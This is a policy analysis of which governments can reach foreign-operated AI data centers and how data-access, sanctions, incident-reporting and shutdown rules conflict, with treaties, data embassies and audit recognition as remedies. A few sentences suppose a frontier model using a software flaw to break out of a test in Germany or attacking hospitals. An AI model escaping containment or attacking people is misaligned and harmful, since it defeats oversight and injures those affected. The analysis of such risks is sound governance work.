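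At Nscale's site at Glomfjord, at least five governments have some claim.

| Government | Basis of its claim | What it can most easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The building is on its territory | The site, its staff and its electricity |
| United Kingdom | Nscale is a British company | Nscale's head office and directors |
| Singapore | Spring, the tenant, is registered there | Spring's directors and company records |
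| China | ByteDance, Spring's reported parent, has its headquarters in Beijing | ByteDance's managers and engineers |
| United States | The chips are American | Nscale's supply of new chips |

The American claim depends on where the technology came from, so it would still apply even if every company involved moved. These claims are usually compatible. For example, Britain could require Nscale to keep customer records for two years while Norway required it to practice shutting down a rack, and Nscale could do both.

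### How often the operator is foreign

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how common this overlap is. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they searched for data center projects in 193 countries. They began by asking an AI search tool the same question about each country, then checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They then looked for each project's operator, defined as the company that ran the site or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

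| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but these included many of the most expensive. A government that builds a data center at home to escape foreign influence may therefore end up with an American operator, particularly if the site is for AI.

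Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the rest, the US government has a claim to about three quarters of the total:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

This number is much less certain than those in the table. More than a third of the investment has no known operator. If American companies run all of it, the result would rise to about 93%. But China discloses little about its data centers, so a complete count could also lower the American share. The 54% comes from a survey of very large "hyperscale" sites and may not hold for smaller ones. The search was for "sovereign compute projects," which probably turned up more government-promoted projects than ordinary commercial ones. The data also stop in 2024, before most of the deals described in earlier sections.

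A government's claim is also limited by what the operator itself can access. The study's list of operators includes Equinix, which mainly sells colocation space. The US government could order Equinix to identify a tenant in a data center abroad, but Equinix couldn't hand over the tenant's prompts because it has no access to them.

### A record that one country demands and another protects

In 2013, American prosecutors in a drug case ordered Microsoft to hand over emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court agreed that the law didn't cover data in Ireland. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Prosecutors still need a warrant or other legal process.

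However, under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order to disclose personal data has no force in the EU by itself unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still be able to justify the transfer on other grounds in the GDPR. If it transfers the data without valid grounds, it can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

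Suppose an American cloud company rents chips in Frankfurt to a Chinese developer, and American prosecutors demand all the data the company holds on the account. The names and home addresses of the developer's directors and any prompts that identify users are personal data, but the number of chips rented usually isn't. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data when that access would conflict with European law.

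Putting the machines in Europe doesn't remove the risk. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 also restricts disclosure. It forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and can lose their business licenses. If the Chinese developer's model attacked a German company, German investigators could get the rental records in Frankfurt from the operator, but the developer would need Beijing's permission to send the investigators test transcripts from Hangzhou.

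Richardson and colleagues note that China, like the United States, has laws that compel its companies to give the government data they hold abroad. A Chinese cloud company in Frankfurt could therefore face the same conflict as Microsoft. The United States also restricts disclosure to China. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes a Justice Department program that bans most bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and certain other countries.

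A safety law can limit these conflicts by requiring operators to keep only what investigators are likely to need. A file listing a company's name, parent company and chip-hours creates far fewer problems than a year of prompts. Encryption also helps when only the customer has the key, because the CLOUD Act doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt what they store. However, an operator that runs the model, as Amazon does on Bedrock, generally has to process readable text at some point.

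### An incident report that reveals secrets

An incident report can describe an unfixed security flaw, and governments treat such flaws as valuable. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days. It also forbids anyone who finds an undisclosed flaw from sharing it with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

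In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by companies worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry.

A frontier model can now find flaws like this by itself. If a Chinese developer's model used one to break out of a test in Germany, the host could violate the Chinese rules by reporting fully to the German authorities, or German law by leaving details out. A German host with no business in China would be in an easier position.

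A regulator that receives a report may also be unable to share it abroad. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the British bill would let regulators tell foreign authorities about an incident likely to have a significant impact in their country. According to Telecompaper, the government moved in October 2026 to restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The restriction makes sense for keeping secrets from hostile states, but the regulator would apparently need another way to warn Japan or India if a model on a British machine attacked hospitals there.

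Reporting in two stages would avoid much of the problem. The first report could give the time of the incident, the machines involved, the likely victims and a contact person, which is enough for the host state to preserve evidence and issue warnings. Technical details could follow through the product's maker or an agency that both governments trust. Operators should send the first report even if the second is still in dispute.

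### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in Gujarat that accounts for about 8% of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara over Russia's war in Ukraine. Four days later, Microsoft suspended some of Nayara's services, including email and Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting software. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data.

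Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licenses in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. India's government had already said that it did not recognize unilateral sanctions. On July 30, Microsoft restored the services and Nayara dropped the case, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract.

Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian, but EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done there, and Microsoft has large subsidiaries in Ireland. Microsoft said little publicly about how it had interpreted the sanctions. A third government's rules can thus affect a multinational operator's service to a foreign customer, and the customer may find out only when the service stops.

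Nayara lost office software for about eight days. Losing a hosted AI model could be more dangerous for a company that relied on it to run a refinery. The company could move an open-weight model to an Indian host, but it would have to replace a closed model if the developer also followed the EU's sanctions.

An operator can also break the law by obeying a foreign government. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Iran and Cuba. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, canceled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's branch in Hamburg. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company can normally cancel a contract without giving reasons, but must prove it was not obeying the American sanctions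 if the evidence suggests it was. The court also told German judges to consider whether forcing the company to continue the contracts would harm it disproportionately.

China has a broader law. Since 2021 it has forbidden organizations to help carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies, and it lets those companies sue for damages. If a cloud company with offices in Shanghai cut off Tencent to comply with the American rule on remote access to chips, Tencent might sue it under this law. It isn't clear whether a Chinese court would consider the American rule discriminatory, and the cloud company would have to decide whether to comply before finding out.

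Contracts can help customers anticipate a suspension, though they can't cancel a government's order. A clause allowing suspension "to comply with applicable law" doesn't specify which countries' laws the operator means. A better clause would name the governments whose orders can trigger a suspension, limit the suspension to what the order requires, and give the customer time to retrieve its data where that is legal. A&O Shearman reports that companies are already specifying who deals with each regulator and resisting broad termination rights.

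Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise is useful to European customers, but a court may take months to rule, and Microsoft might have to obey the order in the meantime. The promise would not have helped Nayara, which is in India and lost its service without any court order.

### Britain's attempt to reach developers abroad

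A government that could bind the foreign developer directly might not need to press the operator so hard. Britain is trying this. On October 12, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect against AI cyberattacks and loss of control. In that statement (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), he also mentioned reporting "near misses," which would fill a gap in rules that cover only incidents that cause damage.

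The clause on inspecting and testing AI companies followed a week later. It would also let ministers require developers to test their own models, and penalize those that refused. Smith, who opposes rushing the clause through, explains how it could apply to a developer with no British office. If a data center or an energy company used a model, or a product built on an open-weight model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. A Chinese developer could then have duties under British law because someone in Britain had downloaded its model, even if the developer had signed no contract and didn't know about the download.

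The clause would add least where developers already cooperate. According to Narayan, the government has worked with developers and the United States to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to models, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain also doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. A legal power would matter most for a closed model whose developer had refused access, but Britain can't easily collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country.

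Ministers would then have to act through British companies, using the bill's proposed power over suppliers. The government could ask the developer for a test and, if the developer refused, order British companies to stop using its model. But Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order and could forbid the company that received it from discussing it. A developer that doesn't know about the order can't correct a mistake or ask its own government to object.

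Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure fits her argument that heavier regulation causes delay. But Britain had delays without an AI law like the EU's, so some of them must have other causes.

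None of these British powers is in force.

### Representatives, treaties and data embassies

The EU and South Korea already require some foreign developers to appoint a local representative. Under the EU AI Act, the representative of a general-purpose model's provider must keep the model's technical documents for ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. It must also resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. This gives the regulator a local address and access to the documents, but the representative may be a small law firm that can't change or stop the model.

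A representative may not be worth suing either. In 2021 the High Court in London dismissed a data protection claim against the British representative of an American company because the representative was not liable for the company's violations. Legislators who want a representative to pay the developer's fines need to write that into the law, and they should expect representatives to charge much more.

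Since August 2026, an EU law on electronic evidence has required cloud companies that serve the EU to designate an office or representative there to receive prosecutors' orders for data. If an order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU, the company can object within ten days, and a court decides whether to uphold the order. AI safety laws could use the same procedure for orders to hand over records, but ten days is far too long for an emergency shutdown.

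A treaty between the two governments can remove the conflict. The United States has CLOUD Act agreements in force with Britain and Australia. Under each agreement, investigators in one country can send orders for evidence of serious crimes directly to companies in the other, and both governments agree to lift legal barriers to answering those orders. If the target of an American order is neither an American nor living in the United States, a provider can ask a judge to cancel the order when it believes that complying would break the law of a country with such an agreement.

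These agreements cover evidence, so they wouldn't settle who can shut down a model. A treaty on hosted AI could give the host state final authority over emergency shutdowns on its territory and require it to tell the developer's government within hours. The operator's home government would agree not to order shutdowns in another country without first consulting that country's government. Such terms are plausible between Britain and the United States but much harder to imagine between the United States and China, where the conflicts are worst.

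With a data embassy, the host state instead gives up much of its authority. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps backups of essential government records in a Luxembourg data center, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's server room without permission. Monaco has since made a similar arrangement. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' cloud data stay under the law of the customers' home countries. In 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that includes several kinds of data embassy.

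A data embassy works well for a small country that wants its land register to survive an invasion. It could also reassure a developer worried that the host state might demand its weights, though it would protect the weights only as long as the host state kept its word. But it weakens model safety. If a foreign developer ran a frontier model in a data embassy and the model began attacking local hospitals, the host state might need a foreign government's permission to inspect or stop it. A host state that offers data embassies should exclude commercial frontier models or keep the right to disconnect them in an emergency.

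### Accepting another country's audit

A cloud company with sites in ten countries could face ten security audits, each giving another group of inspectors a list of the company's weaknesses. With mutual recognition, one audit would count in all ten countries. About 30 countries, not including China, already do this for security tests of products such as firewalls and smart cards, under an arrangement called Common Criteria. They generally accept one another's certificates only up to a modest level of testing.

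Aviation shows why a country should keep some power of its own. The EU and the United States rely heavily on each other's safety approvals for aircraft, which has saved both sides years of duplicate work. This mutual recognition still left the EU free to act when it lost confidence in the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes within five months. The EU grounded the plane in March 2019, a day before the United States did, and reviewed the design itself before letting the plane fly again.

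Data center operators could benefit from the same arrangement. Host states could accept a foreign audit of a site's guards, networks and shutdown drills, while keeping the right to inspect after an incident. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 are an early step toward shared testing of models, but they don't oblige either government to accept the other's findings. An audit also can't resolve a conflict over a customer's records, because that dispute is about who may see them.

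| Way out | What it solves | What it leaves open | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's October clause | Gives ministers a power over developers abroad | Collecting fines from companies with no British assets | Not in force |
| Local representatives | Someone to contact, and access to documents | Stopping the model | In force in the EU and South Korea |
| Treaties on evidence | Conflicts over some criminal records | Shutdowns, and evidence in China | American agreements in force with Britain and Australia |
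| Data embassies | A guest country's fear of the host state's law | The host state's ability to inspect or stop a model | In use in Luxembourg for government data; Bahrain has a wider law |
| Mutual recognition of audits | Repeated inspections | Conflicting orders | In force for some security products, not for frontier models |

### If the developer is within reach

A state has less need for operator duties if it can bind the developer directly, but it may be unable to enforce its laws against a company abroad. European data protection authorities have repeatedly fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company that built a database of billions of photographs from the internet. When the Dutch authority added a €30.5 million fine in September 2024, it said that Clearview had not changed its behavior after the earlier fines and that it would look into holding the company's managers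 personally liable. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

Anthropic and Google, by contrast, have offices and customers in Britain and the EU that they don't want to lose, so a regulator that asks them for test results can expect an answer. Making Amazon repeat Anthropic's safety tests on Claude would add cost, and the two companies could give regulators inconsistent accounts of the same model. The host of a closed model from a cooperative developer can therefore have few testing duties.

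The operator's safety duties are still necessary because the developer doesn't have all the evidence. Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts that Amazon reviews on Bedrock, and a developer that rents chips may not have the data center's visitor logs. The developer may also be slow to respond, or its home government may forbid it to cooperate. A host state that has required the operator to keep records and prepare for a shutdown can then rely on the operator instead.

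Power over the developer of an open-weight model matters mainly before release. A state might persuade Moonshot to test its next model more carefully, but it would still need operators to act on the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

When a foreign developer rents chips for training, the operator's duties depend less on whether the developer cooperates than on whether anyone would notice if it didn't. A developer that has promised a government to report its large training runs can leave one out. Officials can check for omissions using the operator's record of who rented 10,000 chips, without asking another government for permission.
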